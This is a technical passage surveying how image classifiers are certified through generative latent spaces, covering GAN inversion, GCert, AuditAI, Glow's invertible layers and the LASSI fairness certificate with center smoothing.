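*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021), which introduced e4e, accepts slightly worse reconstruction in exchange for better edits. *Robust GAN inversion* (2023) describes the opposite choice, using the larger W+ space, which greatly improves the reconstruction of real pictures but makes the codes harder to edit. According to *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022), extra optimization steps within a single method also improve reconstruction but make editing harder, perhaps because the code overfits to one picture. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction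 and Editability* (2023) links this trade-off to dimension, and tests the link by enlarging the latent space and by optimizing StyleGAN's noise inputs along with the code.

The dimension of the latent space matters, as an extreme case shows. If the latent space were pixel space and G returned its input unchanged, every photograph would have an exact code. But a segment between two photographs' codes would decode to pixel-by-pixel blends of them, and a certificate over that segment would have no advantage over one in pixel space.

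The benchmark by Lopez and colleagues does not show the conflict. E4e, the encoder designed for editing, has both the worst editing scores and the worst reconstructions in their comparison. The scoring method may explain this. As they describe it, they add an attribute such as glasses to pictures that lack it, then measure how far the edited pictures are, as a group, from the unedited ones, so a method that changed nothing would get a perfect score. They may have meant to compare the edited pictures with real pictures that have the attribute, but a method would still score better for preserving backgrounds and other details.

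Wang and colleagues also tried warping the residual x − G(z) to follow the landmarks of the edited face and then adding it to the edited picture, but this still left obvious artefacts. A network that learns to realign the lost details worked better, but they report that it can fail when the viewpoint changes a lot.

### GCert: certifying a direction in latent space

GenProve needs two pictures as endpoints. Yuan and colleagues object that a suitable second picture may not exist, and that faces interpolated between two head positions may also change gender. GCert instead starts from one code z and moves it in a chosen direction:

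x′ = G(z + δs),

where s is a vector of length 1 that stands for a change such as closing the eyes, and δ is the size of the change. As δ grows from 0 to its maximum, the codes form a line segment. Yuan and colleagues impose two requirements on the generator, so that the segment contains all the intended pictures and no others.

Independence means that moving along s changes only one property. To find such directions, GCert computes the Jacobian J(z), a matrix that shows how much each pixel changes when each latent number changes slightly. It separates JᵀJ into a low-rank part and noise, and extracts perpendicular directions from the low-rank part. Yuan and colleagues found about 35 directions for CelebA-HQ, but only 2 to 4 for CIFAR-10. To change only one region of the picture, they also project the direction onto those that leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

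However, a person may not see perpendicular directions as separate properties. The Jacobian also describes the generator only near z, but the certified segment may extend much further.

Continuity means that the picture changes in proportion to the code. For some constant C and any two codes z₁ and z₂,

‖z₁ − z₂‖ / C ≤ d(G(z₁), G(z₂)) ≤ C·‖z₁ − z₂‖,

where d is a distance in meaning that Yuan and colleagues leave implicit. They retrain the generator with an extra penalty to achieve this. In each training step, they pick two codes, z₀ and z₁, and a point z_λ a share λ of the way from z₀ to z₁. The penalty is evidently meant to be

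‖λG(z₁) + (1 − λ)G(z₀) − G(z_λ)‖,

although the published formula has a different sign in one term. The penalty is zero when the intermediate picture is a pixel-by-pixel blend of the other two, which is the double exposure that latent-space methods try to avoid. The usual GAN training loss, which Yuan and colleagues keep, counteracts this by favouring realistic pictures.

They estimated C at between 2 and 5 from 10,000 inputs, which supports continuity but does not prove it. The lower limit in the formula is also hard to reconcile with their finding that some latent directions do not change the content of the picture, because two codes that differ only along such a direction violate the limit.

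Once the segment is fixed, a verifier can trace it exactly through G and the classifier N if both are piecewise affine. Yuan and colleagues met this condition by replacing the sigmoid or tanh at the end of the generator with a combination of ReLUs. For a network with L layers of at most w neurons, they give the complexity of a complete analysis as (2ʷ)ᴸ for a region of inputs and (w²)ᴸ for a segment.

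### What "complete" means for a real photograph

Yuan and colleagues describe GCert as the first certification for changes of this kind that is sound and complete, meaning that it proves a property exactly when the property is true. The claims of soundness and completeness concern pictures on the generator's manifold, the set of all pictures that G can produce. The definition of a change assumes that x belongs to this set, and the algorithm computes z as G⁻¹(x).

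Their argument for soundness depends on the same assumption. They reason that if the segment missed one of the changed pictures, two different codes would have to produce the same picture, and that continuity rules this out. The argument does not cover a changed picture that has no code.

If a photograph x lies outside the generator's manifold, inversion returns a code z whose image G(z) only resembles x, so a proof covers G(z) and its variations but not x. Counterexamples don't carry over to x either, because N may change its label on a variation of G(z) even though it is stable on the true variations of x. GCert is therefore still complete for questions about G(z), but it is neither sound nor complete for x.

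In a footnote, Yuan and colleagues call the mapping from x to z "straightforward and well-studied" and cite Wang and colleagues, who mainly argue that a short code inevitably loses information. They add that conventional generative models provide this mapping by design, citing the VAE and Glow. Of the two, only Glow has an exact code for every image, and Yuan and colleagues did not test it.

Their weather and artistic-style changes avoid inversion by using CycleGAN, which takes the photograph as input, together with a number δ for the strength of the effect. This resembles Wong and Kolter's generator and should preserve much more detail than inversion would. CycleGAN is trained to recover a picture after converting it to the other style and back. This does not ensure that the output at δ = 0 equals the photograph, so the set may still leave out x.

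### GCert's results

The certification tests started from real pictures, but Yuan and colleagues do not report how they inverted the digits and faces or how large the reconstruction errors were. It is therefore unclear how close the certified pictures were to the originals.

| Task | Pictures | Generator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits, four classifiers | 100 from MNIST | DCGAN | Label constant up to an average rotation of 41.1° to 90.0° |
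| Deciding whether two faces match | 100 pairs from CelebA | WGAN | Answer constant on 97.6% to 100% of the segment when the head turns, 60.3% to 69.7% when the eyes change |
| Choosing a steering angle | 500 dashcam pictures | CycleGAN | Certified for 97.5% in light rain, 70.9% in heavy rain, 96.2% in light fog and 61.7% in heavy fog |

The digit certificates took about 1 to 4 seconds each. The driving tests used AI², a faster verifier that is sound but not complete, so loose bounds may explain some of the failures. BigGAN and StyleGAN appear only in demonstrations of the changes, and CelebA-HQ pictures were too large for current verifiers.

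StyleGAN also multiplies its features by scales that it calculates from the code, so it isn't piecewise affine. The inversion methods with the lowest published errors are therefore for a generator that GCert did not certify. Their errors are weak evidence of how accurately DCGAN and WGAN, which GCert did certify, can reconstruct real images.

In the face test, the classifier compares two photographs, and GCert changes one of them through the generator. A poor reconstruction could therefore affect the answer. If inversion makes the face in that photograph look less like the person, the certificate applies to a different comparison from the one the user asked about.

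Yuan and colleagues also compared GCert with DeepG, an earlier verifier that uses the mathematical formulas for rotations and shifts. For rotations of up to 30° in either direction, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on a pixel's value was 0.075 with GCert and 0.120 with DeepG. They describe this as a reduction of "around 40%" in the results and as "around 60% tighter" in the introduction. The 60% figure is probably based on DeepG's gap being 60% wider than GCert's.

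However, DeepG's limits contain every true rotation of the digit, whereas GCert's contain the pictures that a DCGAN generates in place of those rotations. If the DCGAN leaves out some true rotations, GCert's limits may be narrower simply because they cover less.

To check the generated rotations, Yuan and colleagues drew the smallest rectangle around each digit and tested whether the rectangle's angle stayed within the expected range. All 10,000 checks passed, which shows that the digits turn as intended but not that their pixels match those of a rotated original.

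### AuditAI: a classifier that shares the generator's latent space

AuditAI first considers a certificate through the decoder but rejects it because it is unrealistic to assume that the generator inverts the encoder, and because convex bounds in pixel space become very loose. It instead builds a classifier from the encoder E of a generative model followed by a small network C, which has five layers in the experiments. The verifier only has to analyse C.

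An auditor writes a "unit test", such as a requirement that a glasses detector stay correct when the pose changes. The test allows selected latent numbers to vary by up to ε around E(x). The verifier then uses CROWN-IBP, a tighter form of bound propagation, to check whether C returns the correct class throughout this range. The training loss includes the same bounds, so training also makes C easier to verify.

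Like any certificate computed after the encoder, this one covers x regardless of the reconstruction error, so AuditAI is right that the method doesn't need a perfect generator. But the latent range represents a change of pose only if the encoder maps images with a changed pose into that range.

The ImageNet encoder comes from BigBiGAN, a GAN that learns an encoder during training. The encoders for chest X-rays, faces and photographs of towers come from GAN inversion. The table gives the verified error, which is the share of test images for which there is no proof that the model's answer is correct over the whole latent range. The range is given as a percentage of a nominal value for each latent space.

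| Task and change | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes, variation within a class | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays, variation within a class | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Glasses on faces, pose | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Vegetation on towers, brightness | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The results at 25% are strong, but those at 100% mean little for the three yes-or-no tasks. A classifier that always gave the more common answer would have a verified error of at most 0.50 at any range.

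The comparison with training in pixel space is harder to interpret because two sections of the paper report it differently. According to the introduction, AuditAI tolerates 25% larger pixel changes on ImageNet at a verified accuracy of 88%. The experiments section gives 20% and describes 0.88 as the verified error, which would leave only 12% of pictures with a certificate.

The researchers also tested whether the certificates hold for real brightness changes, made by editing the pixels of the tower photographs. Of 1,000 certified pictures, they count 96 as open to attack in pixel space at ε = 0.5 and 85 at ε = 1.5, and they conclude that the certification is robust. These counts may be too high, because CROWN-IBP can fail to prove a property that is true. Still, for up to about one certified picture in ten, the latent certificate did not hold for the real change it was supposed to represent.

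AuditAI combines the certified ranges of the training pictures into one overall range for each latent number, based on their mean and standard deviation. When the model is in use, the user encodes a new picture and checks whether the relevant number falls within its overall range. A picture can pass this check while its other latent numbers differ from those of every certified picture, and then no proof covers it. The user could close this gap by running the verifier on the new picture, since C is small.

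### The certificate as a test over plausible pictures

Supporters of these systems can reply that an audit does not need an exact copy of each photograph. The audit tests whether a classifier ignores pose or copes with fog, and a realistic generated face is as legitimate a test case as a photographed one. Yuan and colleagues add that GCert's guarantees do not cover changes the generator has not learned, but that a user can retrain the generator on examples of a missing kind of picture. Yuan and colleagues report that a few dozen examples are enough to add a new change.

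AuditAI provides some evidence that the generated pictures are plausible. People shown pairs of real and generated chest X-rays did little better than chance at identifying the generated one for latent changes up to ε = 1.0. At ε = 4.0 and above, they identified it more than 70% of the time. AuditAI therefore recommends that auditors report results only for the realistic range.

This defence supports claims about a classifier's general behaviour, but not claims about a particular person, such as that a face recognition system would still match this passport photograph if the holder wore glasses. A generated X-ray can look real and still lack the fracture shown in the patient's own X-ray.

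Retraining the generator does not remove the difficulty either. The retrained generator can produce new kinds of picture, but its latent space has the same dimension as before, so most photographs still have no exact code. Even PTI, which retrains the generator on the single photograph being inverted, leaves an error.

Even as a general test, the certificate may be too favourable. Inversion tends to remove the hands, shadows and unusual accessories that Wang and colleagues list, any of which could plausibly make a classifier fail. An auditor who starts with 100 difficult photographs may therefore certify 100 easier images. A simple precaution is to run the classifier on each photograph and its reconstruction and report, alongside the certified results, how often the two labels differ.

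## How Glow encodes an image and recovers it exactly

Glow's encoder E calculates a photograph's latent code directly, without the search that a GAN requires. E consists of many simple layers, each with a formula for its inverse, and the decoder D applies these inverses in reverse order to recover the photograph. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) reports that generating a 256 by 256 picture takes about 0.13 seconds on one graphics card. Encoding requires a similar amount of computation, so it is far faster than optimizing a GAN code.

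### The layers and their inverses

Kingma and Dhariwal train the encoder to maximize the probability density that the model assigns to real pictures. If z = E(x), h₀ = x and hᵢ is the output of layer i, the log-likelihood of a picture is

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + Σᵢ log |det(∂hᵢ/∂hᵢ₋₁)|,

where p_Z is a simple density, typically a standard normal distribution. The determinant gives the factor by which a layer enlarges a small volume around its input. For example, the one-number layer y = 2x turns an interval of length 0.1 into one of length 0.2. Both intervals have the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at y, and the layer adds log 2 to the log-likelihood.

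For a 64 by 64 colour picture, the matrix in this formula has 12,288 rows and columns. Calculating the determinant of a general matrix of that size at every training step takes too much computation, so Glow uses only layers whose determinants are easy to calculate. In the table, h and w are the height and width of the layer's input. The input's channels are the values stored at each position, which at first are the three colour values.

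| Layer | Encoding | Decoding | Term in the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation normalization | y = s·x + b for each channel | x = (y − b)/s | h·w·Σ log \|s\| |
| Invertible 1×1 convolution | y = Wx at each position | x = W⁻¹y | h·w·log \|det W\| |
| Affine coupling | y_a = s·x_a + t, y_b = x_b, with s and t calculated from x_b | x_a = (y_a − t)/s, x_b = y_b | Σ log \|s\| |
| Squeezing | Moves each 2 by 2 block of positions into the channels | Moves it back | 0 |
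| Splitting | Puts half of the channels straight into the latent code | Rejoins the halves | 0 |

Activation normalization rescales and shifts each channel. Kingma and Dhariwal choose the initial scale and shift so that each channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on the first batch of images, and train both like any other parameters after that.

The 1×1 convolution multiplies the c channel values at each position by the same c by c matrix W. This mixes the channels, so that the next coupling layer changes a different combination of them. W starts as a random rotation, whose log-determinant is 0. Kingma and Dhariwal also describe a factorized form,

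W = PL(U + diag(s)),

where P reorders the channels, L is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal, and U is upper triangular with zeros on its diagonal. The log-determinant is then the sum of log |s|, and the cost of calculating it grows with c instead of c³. W is invertible as long as no entry of s is zero. An entry of zero would make the log-likelihood minus infinity, so training keeps away from it.

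The coupling layer is the only nonlinear layer in Glow. It divides the channels into two halves, x_a and x_b, and passes x_b to a small convolutional network that returns log s and t. It then scales x_a by s, shifts it by t, and outputs x_b unchanged as y_b. The decoder runs the same network forward on y_b to get the same s and t, then undoes the shift and scaling to recover x_a.

The network does not need to be invertible, because inverting the layer never requires running the network backwards. It may give the same shift for different inputs, as t = x_b² does for 2 and −2. The only requirement is that s is never zero, and taking the exponential of log s ensures this. The determinant is also simple, because each value in y_a depends on only one value in x_a, which is multiplied by its scale, and y_b does not depend on x_a. The matrix of derivatives is therefore triangular, and its determinant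 is the product of the scales.

*NICE* (Dinh, Krueger and Bengio, 2014) introduced coupling layers that mainly add a shift. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) added the scaling, squeezing and splitting that Glow uses. The shift-only version suits exact verifiers better because it is piecewise affine when its network is, and *VeriFlow* (2024) builds on it for verification.

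### Why the code is as long as the picture

Squeezing and splitting let later layers work on a smaller grid without losing any values. A 64 by 64 picture starts with 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, and Kingma and Dhariwal's models for pictures of this size have four levels. Each level squeezes its input, applies 48 steps of normalization, convolution and coupling, and then, except at the last level, splits off half of the values.

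| Level | Size after squeezing | Values added to the code | Values passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 × 12 | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| 2 | 16 × 16 × 24 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| 3 | 8 × 8 × 48 | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 × 96 | 1,536 | 0 |

The values added to the code again total 12,288. Glow adds half of them after the first level, and the Real NVP paper associates these early values with local, fine-grained features.

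With differentiable layers, the code cannot be shorter than the picture. Suppose pictures have n values and codes have k. If D(E(x)) = x for every picture x, then by the chain rule the derivative matrix of D times that of E is the n by n identity matrix, which has rank n. The derivative matrix of E has only k rows, so the product has rank at most k, and k must be at least n. The same argument applied to E(D(z)) = z shows that n must be at least k, so the two are equal. The likelihood formula also requires this, because it uses a determinant and only square matrices have determinants.

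Because reconstruction is perfect, the code has to store everything in the picture, including camera noise, as Dinh, Krueger and Bengio note. The layers are invertible for any input, so even a picture of pure static has an exact code, and having a code doesn't show whether a picture is realistic.

Exact inversion does not depend on training. Kingma and Dhariwal initialize the last convolution of every coupling network to zero, so each coupling layer at first returns its input unchanged. The untrained encoder is therefore linear plus a constant. Its codes decode to exactly the original images, but codes on the line between those of two faces decode to the two images overlaid until training makes the intermediate codes meaningful.

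Researchers usually measure success in training by the number of bits the model would need to store each pixel value, which they calculate from the log-likelihood. Glow needs 3.35 bits on CIFAR-10 and 2.38 on pictures of bedrooms, compared with 3.49 and 2.72 for Real NVP. The lower figures mean that Glow fits the data better, but both models reconstruct images exactly.

For their experiments on faces, Kingma and Dhariwal reduced the pictures to 5 bits per colour value, or 32 brightness levels instead of 256, because this made the generated pictures look better. A model trained this way recovers the reduced picture exactly, but the original photograph can differ from it by up to 7 levels out of 255 if the reduction drops the last three bits. An auditor can make the classifier apply the same reduction to its input, so that the photograph and its reduced version always get the same label.

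### A worked example with two pixels

Consider a coupling layer for pictures with two pixels:

y₁ = x₁,  y₂ = x₂·2^(x₁) + 3·x₁.

The first pixel, x₁, sets the scale to 2^(x₁) and the shift to 3·x₁. For the image (1, 2), the scale is 2 and the shift is 3, so the code is (1, 2·2 + 3) = (1, 7). The decoder reads the first pixel, 1, directly from the code, calculates the same scale and shift, and recovers the second pixel as (7 − 3)/2 = 2. The layer's term in the log-likelihood is log 2, or about 0.69.

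Now let the first latent coordinate vary by τ, from −0.5 to 0.5, and keep the second at 7. These codes form a straight segment centred on the code of the real image. They decode to

x₁ = 1 + τ,  x₂ = (4 − 3τ) / 2^(1+τ).

| τ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.89 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 2.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 |

Suppose a classifier returns class 1 when x₂ exceeds 0.5 and class 0 otherwise. As τ rises, the numerator 4 − 3τ falls from 5.5 to 2.5 and the denominator rises from 1.41 to 2.83, so x₂ falls steadily from about 3.89 to 0.88 and never reaches 0.5. This proves that the classifier returns class 1 for every picture on the curve. The real image is the point at τ = 0, so the certificate covers it without a bound on reconstruction error.

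The pictures lie on a curve that passes through the real image, (1, 2). A straight line in pixel space between the same two end pictures would miss that image, because its midpoint is about (1, 2.39).

No proof can extend the certificate beyond τ ≈ 0.77, where x₂ drops to 0.5 and the classifier changes its answer. The certificate also does not cover the picture (1, 1.9), although it differs from the real image by only 0.1 in one pixel, because its code, (1, 6.8), is not on the segment. Covering it would require a neighbourhood in which the second latent coordinate can also change.

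Bounding one coupling layer by hand is easy, but a full Glow decoder is a very large network. In the 64 by 64 models above, each coupling network has two hidden layers of 512 channels each. The 192 steps together contain about 67 million ReLUs, roughly 900 times the number of neurons in GenProve's decoder, and a certificate through the decoder has to account for all of them. LASSI, the method of Peychev and colleagues, avoids this by certifying after the encoder.

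### Attribute directions

In the two-pixel example, the direction of the segment was arbitrary. A useful certificate needs a direction that corresponds to a change people recognise, such as paler skin. Kingma and Dhariwal obtain one from labelled pictures after training the flow without any labels. They encode all 30,000 faces in CelebA-HQ, calculate the mean code z_pos of the faces with an attribute and the mean code z_neg of the faces without it, and use the difference

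a = z_pos − z_neg.

Glow edits a photograph x by decoding E(x) + α·a for different values of α. At α = 1, the code shifts by the difference between the two group means. *Entropy-Informed Weighting Channel Normalizing Flow for Deep Generative Models* (2024) applies the same formula to a later flow, with α running from −2 to 2.

At α = 0, the result is the photograph itself for any direction a. Likewise, if GenProve's segment ran between the Glow codes of two photographs, its endpoints would decode to those photographs.

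The quality of the other pictures on the segment depends on the direction, which exact inversion does not improve. A direction computed as a difference of means includes every feature in which the two groups differ on average. Suppose one latent coordinate represents glasses and another represents age, with 0 for young and 1 for old. If 60% of the people with glasses are old, but only 20% of those without, the direction for glasses is (1, 0.4). Moving along it adds glasses and makes the face older. If a classifier's output changes along this segment, age may be the cause, and an auditor testing only for glasses could draw the wrong conclusion.

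*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) reports this kind of entanglement in GANs, where adding glasses at first also changed age and gender. The paper corrects the glasses direction by subtracting its projection onto the unwanted feature's direction. In the example, subtracting (0, 0.4) leaves (1, 0), which changes only the glasses. This works only for unwanted features that someone has thought of and can find a direction for.

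Peychev and colleagues tried three alternatives to the difference of means. One trains a linear classifier to detect the attribute from the latent code and uses the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary. The other two extend these methods to account for correlations between attributes.

They also give the lengths of their mean differences for 64 by 64 CelebA faces, from 7.8 for youth to 15.8 for blond hair. A certificate for α between −1 and 1 thus covers a segment about twice as long for blond hair as for youth. The longer segment does not necessarily cover twice as much visible change, so using the same limit on α does not make certificates for different attributes comparable.

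### Searching around the codes of real photographs

In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (ICCV 2021), Yüksel, Stich and colleagues encode real pictures with a flow, slightly change each code z in one of two ways, and decode the results to produce extra training pictures for a classifier. The method needs no attribute labels.

The first adds normal noise with standard deviation ε to every latent coordinate, sometimes limiting each change to at most ε. The second searches for a change Δ that makes the classifier perform as badly as possible:

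1. Start from a random Δ with a length of at most ε.
2. Decode z + Δ, run the classifier on the picture, and calculate the direction in which its loss rises fastest as Δ changes.
3. Move Δ by a fixed step in that direction, and shorten it if it has become longer than ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, and train the classifier on the last picture with the original label.

For CIFAR-10, Yüksel and colleagues used Glow with three levels of 32 steps each and a standard ResNet-18 classifier. The search ran for only three steps, with ε = 1 and a step size of 0.5. The table gives test accuracy after training on 5% or all of the training set.

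| Training method | 5% of the data | All data |
|---|---|---|
| No added pictures | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| Common changes such as mirroring | 64.1% | 95.2% |
| Latent search with a VAE-GAN | 58.9% | 94.2% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures | 73.4% | 95.9% |
| Random latent changes with Glow | 70.1% | 96.3% |
| Latent search with Glow | 80.4% | 96.6% |

The VAE-GAN, a hybrid of the two kinds of generator, inverts only approximately. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that this is why it did worse than simple changes such as mirroring. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the VAE-GAN also had a latent space of only 25 dimensions, against Glow's 3,072, and was trained without mirrored or shifted pictures. When the researchers removed such changes from both methods, the flow still did better, with 58.2% against 49.4% on the small training set. They leave separating the effect of exact inversion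 from that of a better model to future work.

A transfer test is more informative for certifying unfamiliar photographs. Yüksel and colleagues trained the flow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and used it to encode house-number pictures from the SVHN dataset. With 5% of the SVHN training data, the latent search raised accuracy from 81.2% to 90.5%, while a flow trained on SVHN itself reached only 86.9%. The CIFAR-10 flow has an exact code for every house number, although it saw none in training, and the result suggests that pictures decoded from nearby codes are useful too. A GAN trained on animals and vehicles would probably not reproduce a house number closely enough for the search to start.

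The latent search moved CIFAR-10 pictures by an average ℓ2 pixel distance of 4.61, compared with 1.13 for a standard pixel attack limited to 0.03 per value. Yet as a group, its pictures resembled the training data more closely. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures the difference between two collections of pictures, was 3.65, against 23.61 for the pixel attack. Because this measure compares whole collections, it does not show whether each picture still belongs to its original class.

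Distances in latent space are also a poor guide to distances between pictures. Random changes with ε = 0.25, which typically have a latent length of about 10 in 3,072 dimensions, moved the pictures by 4.18 on average. The search moved them further, using changes with a latent length of at most 1. The decoder must therefore stretch some directions much more than others, so a ball around a code can decode to a very elongated set of pictures.

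Yüksel and colleagues then used the same two methods to attack finished classifiers. The table shows how many test pictures each classifier still labelled correctly.

| How the classifier was trained | Random latent changes | Latent search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.5% | 58.8% |
| Against pixel attacks | 76.9% | 36.2% |
| With random latent changes | 94.1% | 71.2% |
| With latent search | 94.6% | 76.4% |

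Training against pixel attacks made the classifier more vulnerable to both kinds of latent change, which supports the case for testing such changes separately.

None of these percentages is a certificate. The 76.4% in the last row is the share of pictures for which a three-step search ended on a correctly labelled picture. A more thorough search might find mistakes that this one missed, as with Gowal and colleagues' handwritten eight, so 76.4% is an upper limit on the share that a proof over the same latent balls could certify, provided the original labels stay correct throughout those balls. Peychev and colleagues say the same of their own tests at a few points along a latent segment.

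The two-pixel curve shows how a test can miss a failure. Suppose another classifier returns class 0 when x₂ is between 1.0 and 1.1, and class 1 otherwise. A tester who tries the five values of τ in the earlier table always gets class 1. But at τ = 0.4, x₂ is about 1.06, so the classifier returns class 0. A proof for CIFAR-10 would have to rule out such failures for the decoder and classifier together, throughout a ball in 3,072 dimensions.

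A search can still disprove robustness, and exact inversion makes such a result more convincing. A misclassified picture found near E(x) is a variation of the real photograph, so a faulty reconstruction cannot explain the failure. A person still has to check that the change has not altered the correct label. Invertibility guarantees only that the decoded picture approaches x as the latent change shrinks to zero. It does not determine how small the change must be to keep the label, although Yüksel and colleagues present exact encoding as a way to guarantee that small latent changes keep it.

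Yüksel and colleagues also point out that a flow maps any neighbourhood of a code to a neighbourhood of the original picture. Suppose a latent ball around the code of a photograph x has radius r, and the encoder stretches distances near x by a factor of at most K. Every picture within pixel distance r/K of x then has its code in the ball. A proof over the full latent ball would therefore cover an ordinary pixel ball around the photograph as well as its larger, more meaningful variations. A proof over a segment would not cover a pixel ball of any size, because a segment decodes to a curve.

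## LASSI: certifying classifiers on real faces with Glow

LASSI is a method for training and certifying image classifiers that begin with Glow's encoder. Peychev and colleagues at ETH Zurich released it in 2021 and presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022. For a given photograph of a face, LASSI certifies that the classifier's answer, such as "smiling", stays the same when an attribute such as skin tone changes. On 64 by 64 pixel faces, it certified this for 98.0% of test photographs, compared with 0.6% for a model of the same design with ordinary training.

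The certificate applies after the encoder, and it covers the altered versions of the photograph only because Glow's encoder exactly inverts its decoder.

### Which faces count as similar

Peychev and colleagues want to certify individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike. To check it, an auditor first needs to know which inputs are similar to x. This is easier when the sensitive attribute is an explicit feature of the data, and *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) certifies such classifiers by randomizing that feature during training. A photograph has no separate entry for skin tone, so LASSI defines similarity in Glow's latent space:

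S(x) = { E(x) + t·a : |t| ≤ ε }.

The vector a is the attribute's direction, usually the difference between the mean codes of faces with and without the attribute. Decoding every code in S(x) gives the similarity set S_in(x), and a model M is individually fair at x if

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in S_in(x).

For faces from CelebA, ε is 1, so each face can move by up to the full difference between the two groups in either direction. The vector for pale skin has length 11.5, so its segment is 23 units long. If several attributes may change together, each has its own vector, and t becomes a list of numbers whose ℓ2 norm is at most ε.

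Individual fairness requires a classifier's answers to be consistent across similar people, but the answers don't have to be correct. A classifier that never predicts "smiling" is individually fair on every photograph, so the share of certified photographs means little unless accuracy is reported too.

### From a photograph to a label

The LASSI model has three parts. Glow's encoder E turns the photograph into a code, a second network R turns the code into another list of numbers called the representation, and a linear classifier C turns the representation into a label. LASSI smooths R and C separately, so the full model is

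M(x) = Ĉ(R̂(E(x))),

where R̂ and Ĉ are the smoothed versions.

Glow stays fixed while R and C are trained, so the SRI Lab's LASSI code encodes each training image once and stores the result. The lab also provides the attribute vectors and warns that recalculating them on different hardware may not give exactly the same numbers. A published certificate should therefore come with the vector it refers to.

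The method trains R to make the labels easy to predict and, through an adversarial loss, to give similar faces similar representations. For each training face x, it samples 10 codes from S(x) and penalizes R according to the largest distance between their representations and that of the original.

Peychev and colleagues compare LASSI with two models that have the same parts and smoothing. The first is trained only to predict the labels. The second is also trained on random codes from S(x), but without an adversarial loss.

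### Center smoothing

LASSI smooths R with the method from *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021), because R outputs a list of numbers and the majority vote used in ordinary randomized smoothing only works for labels. The method runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. A few extreme outputs have little influence on this centre, but they could shift an average by any amount.

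LASSI adds the noise to t alone. It treats R as a function of one number,

g(t) = R(E(x) + t·a),

so every noisy code lies on the straight line through E(x) in the direction a. The noise has standard deviation 0.65. About 12% of the noisy codes therefore lie beyond the ends of the certified segment, and they influence the representation too.

The guarantee follows from a geometric argument. Let r be the smoothed output at x, and suppose a ball of radius ρ around r contains more than half of the noisy outputs at x and more than half of those at every neighbour x′. The smoothed output at x′ is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs at x′. This ball's radius is at most ρ, because the ball around r already contains enough of these outputs. The two balls overlap, because their shares of the outputs at x′ add up to more than one. The distance between their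 centres is therefore at most the sum of their radii, so the smoothed output at x′ is within 2ρ of r.

Nobody can check the noisy outputs at infinitely many neighbours, so Kumar and Goldstein use the same property of normal noise as Cohen and colleagues. If a ball contains a share p of the outputs at x, it contains at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) of them at any neighbour within distance ε. The ball around r must therefore contain a share

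p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε/σ)

of the outputs at x, where Δ is a small allowance for sampling error. With ε = 1, σ = 0.65 and Kumar and Goldstein's Δ of 0.05, p is about 95%. Estimating this share from 10,000 samples requires a further margin of about 1.6 percentage points. The certified radius thus depends on how far R moves for nearly all of the noisy codes, not just for a typical one.

Reducing the noise does not help. At σ = 0.5, the required share, including the margin, is about 99.95%, so the radius depends on roughly the five most extreme of 10,000 outputs. In the supplement to the conference paper, Peychev and colleagues report that the model with ordinary training had a larger average radius for pale skin at σ = 0.5 (42.3) than at σ = 0.65 (33.4).

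Finding the exact smallest ball can be very slow, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. A ball around it needs at most twice the optimal radius, and the bound rises from 2ρ to 3ρ. If a second batch of samples does not confirm that the ball contains enough outputs, the procedure abstains and issues no certificate.

### Comparing two radii

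To certify a photograph x, LASSI takes four steps:

1. Glow encodes x as z = E(x).
2. Center smoothing returns a representation r and a radius d_cs. The smoothed representation of every code in S(x) lies within d_cs of r.
3. Randomized smoothing adds normal noise to r, takes a majority vote of C's answers, and returns a radius d_rs. The smoothed classifier gives the same label to every representation within d_rs of r.
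4. LASSI issues a certificate if d_cs < d_rs.

Suppose d_cs is 4, the noise in step 3 has standard deviation 2.5, and the winning label has a probability of at least 0.99. For two labels, the smoothing formula gives d_rs = 2.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 5.8, which is larger than d_cs, so x gets a certificate. If the probability were 0.9, d_rs would be about 3.2 and x would not get one. The model may still treat x fairly without a certificate, because both radii are cautious estimates.

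Center smoothing has an error probability of 1% and randomized smoothing has one of 0.1%. The probability that at least one fails is therefore at most 1.1%, so the certificate's stated confidence is 98.9%. Computing the certificate took up to 6 seconds per photograph. Center smoothing is the slowest part, and because R̂ is part of the model, a deployed system has to run center smoothing for ordinary predictions too.

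### Where the proof uses the inverse

Let x′ be any picture in S_in(x). The proof has to show that the model gives x′ the same label as x.

1. By definition, x′ = D(z′) for some code z′ = z + t′·a with |t′| ≤ ε.
2. The model receives x′ and encodes it. Because E is the inverse of D, E(x′) = E(D(z′)) = z′, so the new code is back on the segment.
3. Center smoothing now adds noise u to the position along a, and evaluates R at z′ + u·a. This is the same code as z + (t′ + u)·a. Smoothing around x′ is therefore the same as smoothing g around t′ instead of 0, and the result lies within d_cs of r.
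4. Since d_cs < d_rs, the smoothed classifier returns the same label.

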